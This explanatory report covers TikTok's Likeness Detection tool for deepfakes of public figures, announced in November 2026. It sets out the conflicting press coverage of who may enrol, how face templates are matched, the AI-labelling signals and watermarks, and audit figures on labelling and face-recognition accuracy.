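# TikTok's Likeness Detection Tool and deepfakes of public figures

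## What did TikTok announce in November 2026?

On 19 November 2026, TikTok, the short-video platform of the China-based company ByteDance, presented Likeness Detection at its Safety and Innovation Forum in London. The opt-in feature helps people find and report AI-generated videos that appear to show them. The next day, the French news agency AFP reported the "global launch" of a deepfake-detection tool for public figures, ahead of a run of European elections in 2027. CP24 published AFP's story in Canada as *TikTok launches tool to help public figures detect deepfakes globally* (2026).

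The two dates seem to belong to a single announcement, which TikTok presented on 19 November and news agencies carried on 20 November. *TikTok dévoile deux nouveaux outils de détection d'IA générative* (Phelippeaux, 2026) reported that TikTok had gathered about ten European media outlets for the forum, the third of its kind. There Valiant Richey, who handles partnerships and elections globally for the company, introduced the feature alongside a public website for checking whether a file came from TikTok's own AI tools. *Tiktok führt Werkzeug zum Erkennen von KI-Desinformation ein* (2026), by the Austrian agency APA and published in News.at, attributed the news to a company statement on the Friday.

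TikTok also published two newsroom posts, one about clarity and control around AI-generated content and one collecting the updates from the forum. Hutchinson (2026), in *TikTok adds new AI transparency and parental controls*, linked to both and described the feature as a way to protect creators' intellectual property. *TikTok上线AI深度伪造检测工具，为创造者推出“肖像检测”功能* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, drew on TikTok's press release. It reported that TikTok will gradually release an opt-in tool worldwide that lets eligible creators find and flag AI-generated content that may use their likeness without permission. Its summary does not mention politicians or elections.

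The link to elections came from the London forum, where Francesca Scapolo, who leads TikTok's government relations for European elections, said the tool would help politicians and governments identify "potentially AI-generated content that has been shared potentially without their consent", according to an AFP report on CP24. Taken literally, her description means the tool finds possible deepfakes, and a person still has to judge whether a video is fake and whether anyone had permission to make it.

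### Deepfakes and likenesses

A deepfake is an image, video or sound recording made or altered with AI so that it appears to show a real person or event. AFP's definition also includes text. A likeness is a person's recognisable appearance and, under some laws and in some tools, their voice.

People make deepfakes in several ways. In a face swap, software lays one person's face over another's in an existing recording, so the body, room and movements all come from real footage. Voice cloning software uses samples of someone's speech to produce new sentences in the same voice. A forger can then lay this audio over real footage, sometimes redrawing the mouth to fit the words. A model can also generate an entire scene, including the speaker, setting and motion, from a written description or a few photographs. One video can combine these methods. TikTok makes similar distinctions in its guidance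 for creators. A 2024 copy of its help page on AI-generated content lists examples including a real person speaking with altered image, voice or words, a real event modified by AI, and images or videos generated entirely by AI.

Whether a likeness detection tool can find a deepfake depends partly on how the deepfake was made. A search by face could find face swaps and generated scenes, because both show the victim's face. It would miss a cloned voice played over pictures of a parliament building, because there would be no face to compare.

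Press coverage is inconsistent on whether the new tool detects voices as well as faces. Libertad Digital's *TikTok lanza una herramienta abierta para detectar contenidos creados con inteligencia artificial* (2026) indicates that it would track misuse of a person's face or voice, but this is weak evidence. Its subheading mentions only the face, and the article also treats TikTok's figure of more than five billion AI videos as a count of videos made with the platform's own tools, whereas IT之家, which had the press release, reported it as the number of AI-generated videos TikTok had labelled. Until TikTok says otherwise, it is safer to assume that the tool covers only faces.

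### What an enrolled person gets

The tool covers only people who opt in. They must prove their identity to an outside company, and TikTok does not keep the identity documents, according to נהרי (2026), in *לא מה שחשבתם*, a report from London for the Israeli site Mako. Once they are enrolled, TikTok searches uploads for AI-generated content that seems to show them.

Enrolled people see the results inside TikTok. Phelippeaux described a dedicated dashboard that lists videos resembling the person, where they can report AI-generated ones that use their image. Kitson (2026), in *TikTok introduces new AI detection tool to combat deepfakes*, added that enrolled people are notified of suspicious videos or accounts and can send reports directly to TikTok's security staff for investigation. *Полювання на дипфейки* (2026), published by the Ukrainian legal publication Закон і Бізнес, similarly described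 automatic scanning, an alert for each suspicious clip or profile, and complaints sent to moderators from within the service.

In these descriptions, a match does not lead to removal by itself, and TikTok still decides what to do with the video. The tool helps the person best placed to recognise a deepfake find it. Otherwise, that person would depend on a colleague, a journalist or a supporter happening to come across the video.

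The opt-in design is justified because searching for a face means processing data about it, which people may reasonably refuse, but it limits how much the tool can help in an election. A candidate who has never heard of the tool, or who doesn't trust TikTok with an identity check, gets no alerts, however many deepfakes of them are circulating. Those candidates still depend on TikTok's ordinary moderation and on reports from other users.

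### Who may enrol

Reporters who covered the same announcement came away with different answers about who the tool is for.

| Source | Who can use the tool | State of the rollout |
|---|---|---|
| CP24 (AFP) | Politicians and accounts with many followers | "Global launch", with a gradual rollout |
| News.at (APA) | Politicians and accounts with a large reach | Worldwide, step by step |
| Kitson | Politicians and government officials | Introduced |
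| Закон і Бізнес | Officials, politicians and official accounts first | Phased introduction under way |
| IT之家 | Eligible creators | Gradual, worldwide |
| Libertad Digital | Verified creators | Still to come |
| נהרי | Eligible creators, plus accounts of politicians, parties and government bodies | Global launch beginning |
| Phelippeaux | Creators and public figures | A handful of creators so far, more in the coming months |

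נהרי reported from the forum that the tool is open both to creators who meet TikTok's conditions and to political and governmental accounts. That would resolve most of the disagreement between the reports. AFP's "accounts with a large number of followers" would then be a loose rendering of "eligible creators", and reporters who mentioned only politicians or only creators would have each picked the group that suited their story. Euronews' *TikTok rolls out deepfake detection tool for public figures* (2026), for instance, presented the feature as aimed at politicians. This reading fits every row of the table reasonably well, but it is a reconstruction from press reports.

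AFP put no number on "a large number of followers", and the summary of TikTok's press release does not define "eligible". A well-known creator can probably assume that they qualify, but a first-time candidate for a regional council with a few hundred followers or no TikTok account cannot. If eligibility depends on having an account, as the wording from London suggests, a politician who is not on TikTok would have to join to watch for fakes of themselves there.

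Including parties and government bodies is even odder, because a party has no face and only a person can pass an identity check. Perhaps the party's account can enrol its leading figures, or each of them has to enrol separately and the party gets access to the results. The difference would matter to a campaign team of five people looking after forty candidates.

### What "global launch" means

Almost every detailed report qualifies the phrase "global launch", which suggests a finished product available everywhere. AFP used the phrase in its opening sentence and mentioned the gradual rollout in the next. APA likewise wrote that the tool was being introduced worldwide, but gradually. נהרי wrote that TikTok was only starting to launch it, and Libertad Digital used the future tense.

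The French statement is the most concrete. Phelippeaux reported that only a handful of creators had the feature at the time of the forum and that TikTok would extend it over the coming months. This is consistent with AFP's story if "global" describes the area TikTok eventually means to cover and "launch" describes the start of the process. It is hard to reconcile with the headlines, which could easily give readers the impression that politicians across Europe could turn the tool on that weekend.

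The announcement is best read as the start of a staged release that TikTok intends to make worldwide, but that had very few users in November 2026. TikTok does not appear to have announced any wider expansion by early December. It is unknown how many politicians have enrolled, if any, or in what order countries will get the tool. Закон і Бізнес reported that officials and politicians come first, which would make sense with national elections due in 2027, but the only users anyone has described so far are creators.

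### The United States

"Global" is also ambiguous because TikTok is no longer run by one company everywhere. Since January 2026, a joint venture called TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC has provided the platform in the United States and dealt with American authorities in its own name. The venture prepared TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026), which state law requires, and submitted it to California's attorney general on 1 April. In that report, "TikTok" means the joint venture, so the name can refer to different companies depending on who is using it.

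TikTok's US business also publishes its own enforcement figures. *TikTok US shares second-quarter account enforcement data* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the business removed more than 14 million fake accounts and stopped the creation of nearly 65 million spam accounts. These figures describe the US platform and are separate from those TikTok publishes about Europe.

Likeness Detection first surfaced in the United States. In July 2026 the social media consultant Matt Navarra posted about the feature on X. Zachary Kizer, a spokesperson for TikTok US, then confirmed to the technology site The Verge that the company was testing it with "some" American creators. According to Net Influencer's *TikTok Tests AI Likeness Detection Tool, Following YouTube’s Playbook on Deepfakes*, those creators had to verify themselves through Jumio, an identity-checking company, with a live selfie scan and a check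 of an identity document. It is very probably the same tool that TikTok presented in London four months later, because the main features match: voluntary enrolment, an outside identity check, and a search for AI-generated content that uses the person's likeness without consent. The worldwide scope and the explicit invitation to politicians seem to be new in November.

It is unclear whether the November rollout includes the United States. AFP and APA described it as "global" and "worldwide" without naming an exception, and it would be strange to leave out the one country where creators were already testing the feature. But TikTok made the announcement at a London event for European media, with a speaker responsible for European elections, and the joint venture might well have used its own spokespeople to announce a wider American test. The "handful of creators" in the French report could be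 the American testers, a new group in Europe, or some of each.

The division could also affect people outside the United States. A deepfake of a French or Greek candidate can come from an account anywhere. If the search for enrolled Europeans does not cover videos uploaded through the US platform, a forger could easily avoid it by using an American account. TikTok has not explained how the search treats such uploads.

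## How does the tool find a person's face in uploaded videos?

Before Likeness Detection can list a video for an enrolled person, TikTok's software has to classify the video as AI-generated and match a face in it to that person. The steps a user goes through are fairly well documented, mainly because of the July test with American creators. Kocpc's *Following YouTube, TikTok also began testing its own AI portrait recognition tool* reproduces Matt Navarra's post about the test, dated 17 July 2026. Priyadarshini (2026) covered the test the same day in *After YouTube, TikTok is testing its own AI likeness detection tool*. TikTok has not published its method for comparing faces, but most modern face recognition works in the same basic way, so the standard method is a reasonable guide.

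### From opting in to reporting a video

A hypothetical member of the Greek parliament plans to stand again in 2027 and has a TikTok account large enough to qualify for the tool. After opting in, she must first pass the identity check.

Jumio's check in the US test used an identity document and a live selfie. Such checks usually compare the selfie with the photograph on the document. They also look for signs that a living person is in front of the camera, rather than a printed photo, a screen or a mask. This "liveness" check matters for politicians because photographs of them are easy to find. Without it, anyone with a copy of a politician's identity card could use one of those photographs to try to enrol in her name.

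A Greek politician may not deal with Jumio at all. Kitson mentioned only a "certified third party service" for the worldwide version, and TikTok already works with at least one other identity-checking company, Incode. Incode handles appeals for TikTok using a document, a selfie and a liveness check, and TikTok can adjust that process to each market's rules. The politician's procedure could therefore differ slightly from an American creator's.

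TikTok probably also uses the selfie to search for her face, since the search needs a reference image. According to Net Influencer, the disclosure text in the US test covered face-related data used both to verify identity and to search for matches. YouTube states on the help page for its own tool that the selfie video also serves as a reference. If TikTok does the same, the search for the Greek politician starts from one recent picture taken in her office's lighting, while forgers can draw on years of studio portraits and television footage. A system can store several references per person to handle such differences, but TikTok has not said whether enrolled people can add more.

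Once a public figure has enrolled, the tool searches for her face without her having to do anything. It could therefore find a deepfake whose caption never mentions her name, which her staff would be unlikely to find by searching TikTok for her name.

Panamericana Televisión's *Antes de las elecciones europeas 2027* (2026) reported that enrolled users can review and report a post directly from the alert. Each alert presumably leads to an entry in the dashboard that Phelippeaux described. No report explains how the tool flags whole accounts. Software could compare a profile picture the same way as a video frame, or TikTok could flag accounts that repeatedly post matches.

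Suppose her dashboard lists four videos. The first is a fabricated speech in which she promises to cut pensions. Her party made the second with her approval. The third is an obvious joke that puts her face on a marble statue, and the fourth shows a stranger who looks like her. She or someone she trusts has to open all four to tell them apart. She reports the speech to TikTok and leaves the rest alone.

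Reports from November confirm most of this route for the worldwide version, but they give less detail than the reports on the US test.

| Step | US test, July 2026 | Worldwide version, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Joining | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Identity check | Jumio, with an identity document and a live selfie | An unnamed outside company; live selfie likely but unconfirmed |
| Material searched | AI-generated content, newly uploaded | AI-generated content; no word on its age |
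| Results | Posts and accounts to review | Alerts and a dashboard, covering videos and accounts |
| Reporting | From within the tool | From within the tool, to TikTok's staff |

### How software compares two faces

A one-minute video at 30 frames per second contains 1,800 still pictures, but neighbouring frames are almost identical, so a system can sample one or two per second and lose little. In each sampled frame, a face detector marks the position of every face, whoever it belongs to. The software then crops each face and rotates and scales it so that the eyes are always in the same place, because a tilted head could otherwise look like a different person.

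A neural network then converts each cropped face into a face template, commonly a list of 128 or 512 numbers. The individual numbers don't correspond to features such as nose length or eye colour. Engineers train the network on photographs of many thousands of people, adjusting it until pictures of the same person produce similar lists and pictures of different people produce dissimilar ones. A well-trained network is fairly insensitive to lighting, expression and hairstyle, so comparing templates works much better than comparing the pictures directly.

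To compare two templates, the software can treat each one as an arrow and measure how closely the arrows point in the same direction. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

In the formula, a is the enrolled person's template and b is the template of a face in a video. Multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding up the results gives a · b. The length of a template, |a| or |b|, is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Dividing a · b by both lengths gives 1 if the templates, pictured as arrows, point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

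For example, if templates had only three numbers, the politician's might be (2, 1, 2) and the face in the fabricated speech might give (2, 2, 1). Then a · b is 2×2 + 1×2 + 2×1 = 8. Both templates have a length of √9 = 3, so the similarity is 8 / (3 × 3), or about 0.89. A stranger's face in another video might give (−1, 2, 2), which also has a length of 3. For the stranger, a · b is −2 + 2 + 4 = 4, so the similarity is 4/9, or about 0.44.

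The system lists a video if the similarity reaches a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.60, it would list the fabricated speech and leave out the stranger. The score measures only how alike the two templates are, so 0.89 does not mean an 89% chance that the face is hers. What counts as a high score depends on the network. With hundreds of numbers per template, unrelated people usually score close to zero, so a real system might use a threshold well below 0.60.

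A video produces many scores, one for each face in each sampled frame, and the system needs a rule for combining them. If it uses the highest score, it can catch a deepfake that appears for two seconds in a long compilation, but one blurred frame could also set off a false alert. Requiring several matching frames makes false alerts less likely but could miss the short clip. TikTok has not published its rule or confirmed that it uses cosine similarity.

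Most of the computing goes into finding faces and producing templates, which the system has to do only once per video, however many people have enrolled. Comparing a face with one more politician's template takes only about 512 multiplications and some additions. The amount of computing is therefore unlikely to be the main reason so few people had the tool in November.

Face matching suits deepfakes of politicians because a forger wants viewers to recognise the victim, and the network will often rate a face that people recognise as similar to the real one. But a genuine television interview would score at least as high as a good fake, so the score can't show whether AI produced a video. TikTok has to detect AI-generated content separately, and a deepfake that passes as ordinary footage would not appear on the dashboard however well the face matched. The screens that American testers saw described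 a search within AI-generated content, which suggests that TikTok identifies AI videos before it compares faces.

### Raising and lowering the threshold

The threshold largely determines what an enrolled person sees. The table below adds three AI-generated videos, with invented scores, to the two already in the example.

| Video | Shows the politician? | Similarity | Threshold 0.80 | Threshold 0.60 | Threshold 0.40 |
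|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated speech, facing the camera | Yes | 0.89 | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| A colleague who resembles her | No | 0.66 | Not listed | Listed | Listed |
| Face swap in a dim, shaky clip | Yes | 0.62 | Not listed | Listed | Listed |
| Fabricated scene, mostly in profile | Yes | 0.48 | Not listed | Not listed | Listed |
| A stranger | No | 0.44 | Not listed | Not listed | Listed |

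At a threshold of 0.80, every alert is correct, but she misses two of the three deepfakes. Lowering it to 0.60 adds the face swap and a false match on her colleague. At 0.40, she sees all three deepfakes and two videos of other people. No threshold would list only the three deepfakes, because the colleague scores higher than two of them. Only a better network, a better reference image or clearer footage could change that order.

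There is a good case for a fairly low match threshold in a tool like this. A person reviews each match before anything happens to the video, so a false match might take a politician's staff a minute to dismiss, while a missed deepfake could circulate for days. The case weakens as the number of matches grows, because a campaign team facing 300 alerts a day, most of them about other people, will soon stop opening them. Each false match also draws the politician's attention to a video of somebody else, who may be a private citizen unaware of the software's mistake.

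TikTok has not published its threshold, and it may well use different ones for different purposes. For example, it could notify people of strong matches and put weaker ones further down the dashboard. It is also not known whether enrolled people can adjust the threshold. If they can, a party leader with a large staff could accept more false matches than a local candidate working alone.

### What TikTok has left open

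Only Libertad Digital reported that the tool covers voices. AFP's story on CP24 refers to content using a person's "image", Panamericana Televisión wrote "imagen", and Navarra's post on the US test mentions only a creator's face. The enrolment procedure is better evidence than this wording. Its known steps collect a document and a selfie, and no report mentions a voice sample. Software can turn a voice into a template and compare it much as it would a face, but it needs a recording of the real person. TikTok could take one from the enrolled person's own videos, but nothing suggests that it does.

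A search limited to faces could find some deepfakes that use a cloned voice. If a forger lays a cloned voice over real footage of a politician speaking, the tool can still match her face. The video then reaches her dashboard only if TikTok recognises the altered sound as AI-generated.

Net Influencer reported that the system in the US test scanned newly uploaded content once a creator had completed verification. If the tool scans only new uploads, it would miss a deepfake posted the day before a politician enrols unless someone uploaded it again. However, the same article also describes the tool more loosely as scanning "the platform", and the November reports don't make clear whether the worldwide version searches older videos. To do so, TikTok would have to process those videos again or already hold templates of the faces in them, including those of people who never enrolled. Until TikTok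 clarifies this, a candidate has good reason to enrol well before a campaign starts and to have someone search by hand for fakes already in circulation.

The reports refer to content, videos and posts, but none mentions live streams. This gap could matter because a forger can swap faces in real time. The comparison would work on frames from a live stream, but TikTok would have to run it during the broadcast and alert the politician before the stream ended. After that, she might only be able to report the account.

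TikTok has given no figure for how long it takes to alert an enrolled person after an upload. The delay depends on when the system scans the video, whether it sends alerts one by one or in batches, and how soon someone on the person's team opens them. A day's delay may be tolerable for a creator whose face appears in a diet pill advert, but it would do far more harm to a candidate if a fake video announcing their withdrawal appeared the day before the vote.

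## How does TikTok tell that a video was made with AI?

The screens in the US test suggested that TikTok looks for enrolled faces only in videos it already counts as AI-generated. The Singapore broadcaster CNA (2026), in *TikTok launches tool to help public figures detect deepfakes globally*, likewise described the tool as a way to find and report "AI-generated content". If so, the tool will miss any deepfake that TikTok doesn't recognise as AI-generated.

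The narrower search is still an inference, because TikTok has not said which signals the tool uses. In Phelippeaux's account of the London forum, the dashboard lists content that resembles the person, who then reports anything made with AI. The tool might therefore compare faces in every upload and list genuine interviews alongside the fakes. Most of the wording supports the narrower search, which would also spare party leaders hundreds of alerts about their own television appearances.

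TikTok has been more open about how it decides which videos get an AI label, which tells viewers that a video was made or significantly edited with AI. TikTok's *More ways to spot, shape and understand AI-generated content* (2025) lists four signals: the creator's declaration, Content Credentials, an invisible watermark and detection models. Likeness Detection probably uses some or all of these signals.

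### The creator's declaration

TikTok requires creators to label realistic scenes or people that they generated or significantly edited with AI. They can turn on the AI label when they post, or use a clear caption, watermark or sticker, according to *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026), an audit of four platforms.

A declaration proves only that the uploader chose to make it. It covers a single post, so anyone who re-edits or re-records the video and uploads it again has to make a new one. Declarations work with any software, including programs that add no mark, but they depend on honesty. Someone trying to convince voters that a candidate has withdrawn will not declare that they used AI, though a satirist who fakes a speech may well do so. A search that relied mainly on declarations would therefore mostly find deepfakes that already carry a warning.

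The research group AI Forensics examined AI content on TikTok in June 2025 and found that creators had applied all but one of the AI labels (*AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality*, 2025). In August 2026, creators accounted for 37% of the AI labels in the TikTok posts that Rijsbosch and colleagues collected. The samples differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that TikTok now does much more of the labelling itself.

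### Content Credentials

Content Credentials are signed data that record how a file was made, under an industry standard called C2PA. The software that makes or edits the file writes a record of what it did and computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the content. It then signs both with a secret key and attaches them to the file. TikTok can check the signature with the matching public key and recompute the hash to see whether the content has changed.

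In May 2024, TikTok became the first social media company to adopt the standard, according to Goldman's *TikTok will automatically label AI-generated posts using Adobe's Content Credentials* (2024). A valid credential is good evidence of which program produced a file, but a file without one may or may not be AI-generated, because many programs never add credentials. Dana Rao, then Adobe's general counsel, told Goldman that the standard was meant to help people prove their content is authentic, not to catch all AI content.

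The signature exposes changes to the record, but it can't stop someone from deleting the whole record. Editing software that doesn't support the standard often drops the record, and a screen recording is a new file without it. Platforms remove it too. When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their test posts, most of the original metadata was gone. Someone could make a deepfake with a mainstream tool, post it on X and copy it from there to TikTok, and it would arrive without credentials even if nobody had tried to hide its origin. But TikTok was the only one of the four platforms that consistently wrote its AI labels into downloaded files.

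Platforms can also fail to read data that is intact. IPTC (2026), the standards body for the news industry, reported that Meta AI marked its images in ordinary photo metadata instead of Content Credentials, and that TikTok did not recognise them in March 2026. Google and OpenAI both used Content Credentials but followed different versions of the standard, which caused failures on some platforms.

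### The invisible watermark

Because metadata is easy to lose, TikTok began testing an invisible watermark in November 2025 that it said "only we can read". A year later, IT之家 and Elia (2026), in *TikTok lanza un detector de vídeos creados con su propia IA*, reported that TikTok's watermark was called VeraDura, which is probably the same technology.

TikTok has not published how VeraDura works. Invisible watermarks generally make tiny changes to the picture or sound in a pattern that software can recognise. The pattern is spread widely enough that some of it survives when an app compresses the file. Deleting the metadata does not remove the pattern, because it is part of the picture or sound.

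According to TikTok, the company adds its watermark to videos made with its own AI tools and to uploads that arrive with Content Credentials, which can include deepfakes made with other companies' tools. If someone makes a fake speech with Google's Gemini and uploads it with the credentials intact, TikTok adds its watermark. TikTok should then still recognise the video if another user downloads it, strips the metadata and reposts it. The watermark shows that a video was made with TikTok's AI tools or uploaded with Content Credentials, but not that anyone meant to deceive.

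TikTok acknowledges that heavy editing can still damage a watermark, according to EBU (2026), the association of European public broadcasters. EBU judged in September that it was too early to say how well TikTok's detector works. It found that Google's detector missed an AI image after someone photographed it on a screen, and cited a Reuters analysis in which Meta's detector missed some of Meta's own images after cropping. If VeraDura has similar weaknesses, filming one phone's screen with another might be enough to defeat it. A forger can also avoid the watermark entirely by using software from outside ByteDance that adds no credentials.

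### Detection models

Of the four signals, only detection models work without cooperation from the forger or the forger's software. Engineers train these models on real and AI-made material to detect differences between them, such as unusual patterns in fine detail. Nvidia's video detector, which EBU also reviewed, for example, gives each frame a score and the whole video a probability of being synthetic. TikTok runs its own models but has not described how they work.

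A probability is weaker evidence than a valid signature, and these models sometimes flag real videos and miss AI-made ones. Re-editing or re-recording a video can blur the traces they rely on. A face swap may also leave most of the frame genuine, so there are fewer traces to detect. But if a deepfake is unmarked and the uploader doesn't disclose that it's AI-made, a detection model may be TikTok's only automatic way to recognise it.

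It is hard to tell how much TikTok relies on its detection models. The company named them in November 2025, and its labels can indicate that TikTok's own AI detection triggered them. But in July 2026 it credited its labels to the other three signals, according to ChannelX's *TikTok expands AI literacy initiatives and joins C2PA Steering Committee*. The omission of the models may only be loose wording.

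People can also fill some of the gaps. TikTok's *Supporting responsible, transparent AI-generated content* lists alerts from fact-checkers, keyword searches and user reports among its detection methods. It adds that TikTok tries to catch similar versions of misleading clips already spreading elsewhere. Once a fact-checker has exposed one copy of a fake speech, TikTok may be able to find other copies without having to establish again that each was made with AI.

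### The public checking tool

In November, TikTok also announced the formal launch of a free website called Identify AI-Generated Content. The website checks a single file that a user already has, whereas Likeness Detection searches the platform for an enrolled person. According to EBU, TikTok had quietly put a preview of the website online during the summer.

Anyone can use the checker without a TikTok account. Elia reported that it accepts JPG, PNG and WebP images up to 20 MB, and MP4, MOV and MP3 files up to 100 MB. It looks for Content Credentials and VeraDura. According to Kitson, TikTok promises to delete each file immediately after the check and not to train AI on it.

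The checker is meant to recognise only content from TikTok and ByteDance's other apps, including CapCut, Dreamina, Pippit and Hypic. One reason is that other companies' tools do not add VeraDura. But Content Credentials are an open standard, so TikTok could have chosen to report other companies' records too. New laws probably help explain why it didn't. Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, reported that California and EU rules taking effect on 2 August 2026 require makers of generative AI to offer the public a detector for their own output. A checker limited to ByteDance's apps fits that requirement.

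It is unclear whether the checker would find VeraDura in a Gemini video downloaded from TikTok. It might, because TikTok also watermarks some uploads made with other companies' tools.

If a campaign's press officer checked a suspicious clip from a group chat, a positive result would be useful evidence that someone used AI. It would not show what the AI changed, because the checker also covers edited content, and a real speech with an AI-generated background might test positive. A negative result would be very weak evidence that no one used AI, because the clip could come from another company's software or could have lost its marks before it reached the officer.

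A company's AI detector may miss content made with the company's own AI tool. In August 2026, Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS examined 13 companies, including TikTok. Seven appeared to have no dedicated public detector. Of the other six, only one had a detector that identified every test image made with the company's own AI tool.

### How often TikTok labels AI content

Outsiders can test TikTok's labelling by posting AI content and counting the labels, though they can't inspect the signals TikTok uses. Indicator did this in autumn 2025 with 516 posts on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169 of them, about 33%. TikTok labelled content from its own in-app tool but no other AI videos.

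Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. TikTok labelled about a third of them as AI-generated, compared with 67% on LinkedIn and Pinterest and roughly half on YouTube. The results depended partly on which device Indicator used to upload the files.

Rijsbosch and colleagues ran a smaller test with more AI tools on 21 September 2026. They asked ten tools for a hyperrealistic image and video of a person walking down a street. Some tools could make only one of the two, so the test had 17 files. The researchers posted the files on TikTok from an empty account and checked for labels after 24 hours. TikTok had labelled 10 of the 17, or 59%.

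| AI tool | Machine-readable marks in the file | Video | Image |
|---|---|---|---|
| CapCut | Content Credentials, other metadata | Labelled | Labelled |
| Grok | Content Credentials, other metadata | Labelled | Labelled |
| Gemini | Content Credentials, other metadata, invisible watermark | Labelled | Labelled |
| Adobe | Content Credentials, other metadata | Labelled | Not labelled |
| OpenAI | Content Credentials, other metadata, invisible watermark | Not labelled | Not labelled |
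| Runway | Content Credentials, other metadata, invisible watermark | No file | Not labelled |
| Meta AI | Other metadata | No file | Labelled |
| HappyHorse | Other metadata | Labelled | No file |
| Kling AI | Other metadata | Labelled | Not labelled |
| Luma | None | Not labelled | Not labelled |

TikTok labelled six of the eight videos but only four of the nine images. The label on the Meta AI image suggests that TikTok may have fixed the problem IPTC described in March, though one file is weak evidence. The failures with OpenAI's files are harder to excuse, because both carried Content Credentials.

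Luma's two files, which had only a visible watermark, come closest to what a careful forger would upload. TikTok labelled neither, though its detection models may not have examined them. Two files from an account without an audience aren't enough to judge how good the models are, and TikTok might save closer checks for videos that spread.

The same researchers also collected 10,722 posts by real users from TikTok, Instagram, X and YouTube and examined 500 by hand. Among the posts found through keywords such as "war" and "trump", they identified 43 deepfakes, of which only 14, or 33%, had an AI label. That figure covers all four platforms and includes invented events as well as people. It is still probably a better guide to what a candidate will face than the 59%, because the upload test used fresh files with their marks intact. The true share may be even lower, since the researchers counted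 only content with clear signs of manipulation and could have missed the most convincing fakes.

TikTok may recognise a video as AI-made without labelling it. Andy Parsons, who works on the C2PA standard at Adobe, told Indicator that platforms sometimes use Content Credentials internally without showing viewers anything. If TikTok does this, Likeness Detection could search some unlabelled AI videos, and the audits would understate the tool's reach.

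### What the five billion figure counts

Reporters interpreted TikTok's figure of five billion AI videos differently. Libertad Digital took it to mean videos made with TikTok's own tools, while IT之家, working from the press release, took it to mean labelled videos. Phelippeaux wrote that TikTok had identified and categorised that many since 2023.

The press release version is almost certainly right, because it continues a series of similar statements. TikTok reported 1.3 billion labelled videos in November 2025 and more than 3 billion in July 2026. In the July statement, carried by ChannelX, TikTok attributed the labels partly to creators' declarations and Content Credentials, both of which can apply to videos made with other companies' software. Five billion is therefore a running total of videos with an AI label, whichever software made them. It is not a count of deepfakes or removed videos,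 and many of the labelled videos are presumably harmless.

The total grew by about 1.7 billion in the eight months to July and by another 2 billion in the next four. People may be posting more AI videos, or TikTok may have become better at recognising them. Some of the growth could also come from labels TikTok added to older posts.

The figure also can't show what share of AI videos TikTok catches, because TikTok has not published an estimate of how many AI videos users have posted. Five billion labels would cover most of them if the total were six billion, but only a third if it were fifteen billion.

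## How many deepfakes would the tool miss, and how many alerts would be false?

TikTok does not appear to have published any accuracy figures for Likeness Detection. There are none in the launch reports by CP24 and Kitson or in Net Influencer's account of the American test. No outside researcher seems to have tested the tool either, as might be expected when so few people have it. Any estimate must therefore be based on tests of similar technology and some arithmetic.

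Besides missing deepfakes, the tool may send an enrolled person unwanted alerts about videos that show somebody else, or about genuine clips of her that TikTok has wrongly or loosely classed as AI-generated.

### Two illustrations

The rates in these two examples are invented. They show how errors combine and are not estimates of TikTok's performance.

Suppose that people upload 1,000 deepfakes of enrolled politicians, and that TikTok recognises 800 of them (80%) as AI-made and matches the right face in 90% of those 800. The tool would then list 720 deepfakes and miss 280, more than a quarter of the total. TikTok would miss 200 of these because it failed to recognise them as AI-made, and the other 80 because the face comparison failed. Perfect face matching would therefore raise the number listed only to 800.

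Suppose TikTok compares one face from each of 10 million AI videos with the faces of 1,000 enrolled people, for a total of 10 billion comparisons. At one false match per million comparisons, the tool would produce 10,000 false matches, or an average of 10 per person. At one per 100 million, it would produce 100, so about one person in ten would get one.

The number of false matches per person depends on how many videos TikTok searches, and hardly at all on how many people enrol. Ten million videos is a small number for TikTok, which added roughly 16 million AI labels a day between July and November. If it searched 16 million videos a day, the looser rate would give each enrolled person about 16 false matches a day, and the stricter rate would give them about one every six days. Videos with several faces would produce more false matches at either rate.

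False matches are more annoying for people whom forgers rarely target. If a party leader's alerts included 90 deepfakes and 10 false matches, nine in ten would be worth opening. A council candidate with one deepfake and 10 false matches might have to open all 11 videos to find it.

### How accurate face recognition is

The best public evidence on face matching comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests software that companies submit voluntarily. NIST fixes a false match rate for each test and measures how often the software fails to match two photos of the same person. Neurotechnology, which competes in these tests, summarises the results as of 19 October 2026 on its page *FRTE 1:1 Verification*. The median in the table is the middle result among the developers tested.

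| Photos compared | False matches allowed | Missed by the best system | Missed by the median system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two police mugshots | 1 in 100,000 | 0.20% | 0.44% |
| Visa photo and border photo | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.14% | 0.78% |
| The same, with the head turned at least 45° further in one photo | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.24% | 3.85% |
| Two border photos | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.28% | 4.70% |
| Border photo and unattended kiosk photo | 1 in 100,000 | 3.34% | 13.17% |

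The best systems are nearly as accurate when a head is turned, which should help them detect fakes filmed from the side. They do much worse on kiosk photos, many of which show the face from an awkward angle or cut part of it off, and some of which have other people in the background. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* gives almost the same miss rates from March 2026, one in 500 for mugshots and about one in 30 for kiosk photos. But it puts the false match rate for mugshots at one in a million, while Neurotechnology puts it at one in 100,000.

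None of NIST's current tests closely resembles a TikTok video. An older test used press-style photographs of people who weren't trying to face the camera, sometimes with hair or hands over the face. In March 2023, the best system missed 2.93% of those at a false match rate of one in 100,000. By that standard, the 90% in the illustration is low for a leading system and about right for an average one on poor footage. A video also has many frames, and one good frame may be enough for a match.

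All these tests use real photographs, though. Deepfake software may also draw the face slightly wrong. If the caption tells viewers who they are supposed to be seeing, they may accept a likeness that falls below the matching threshold.

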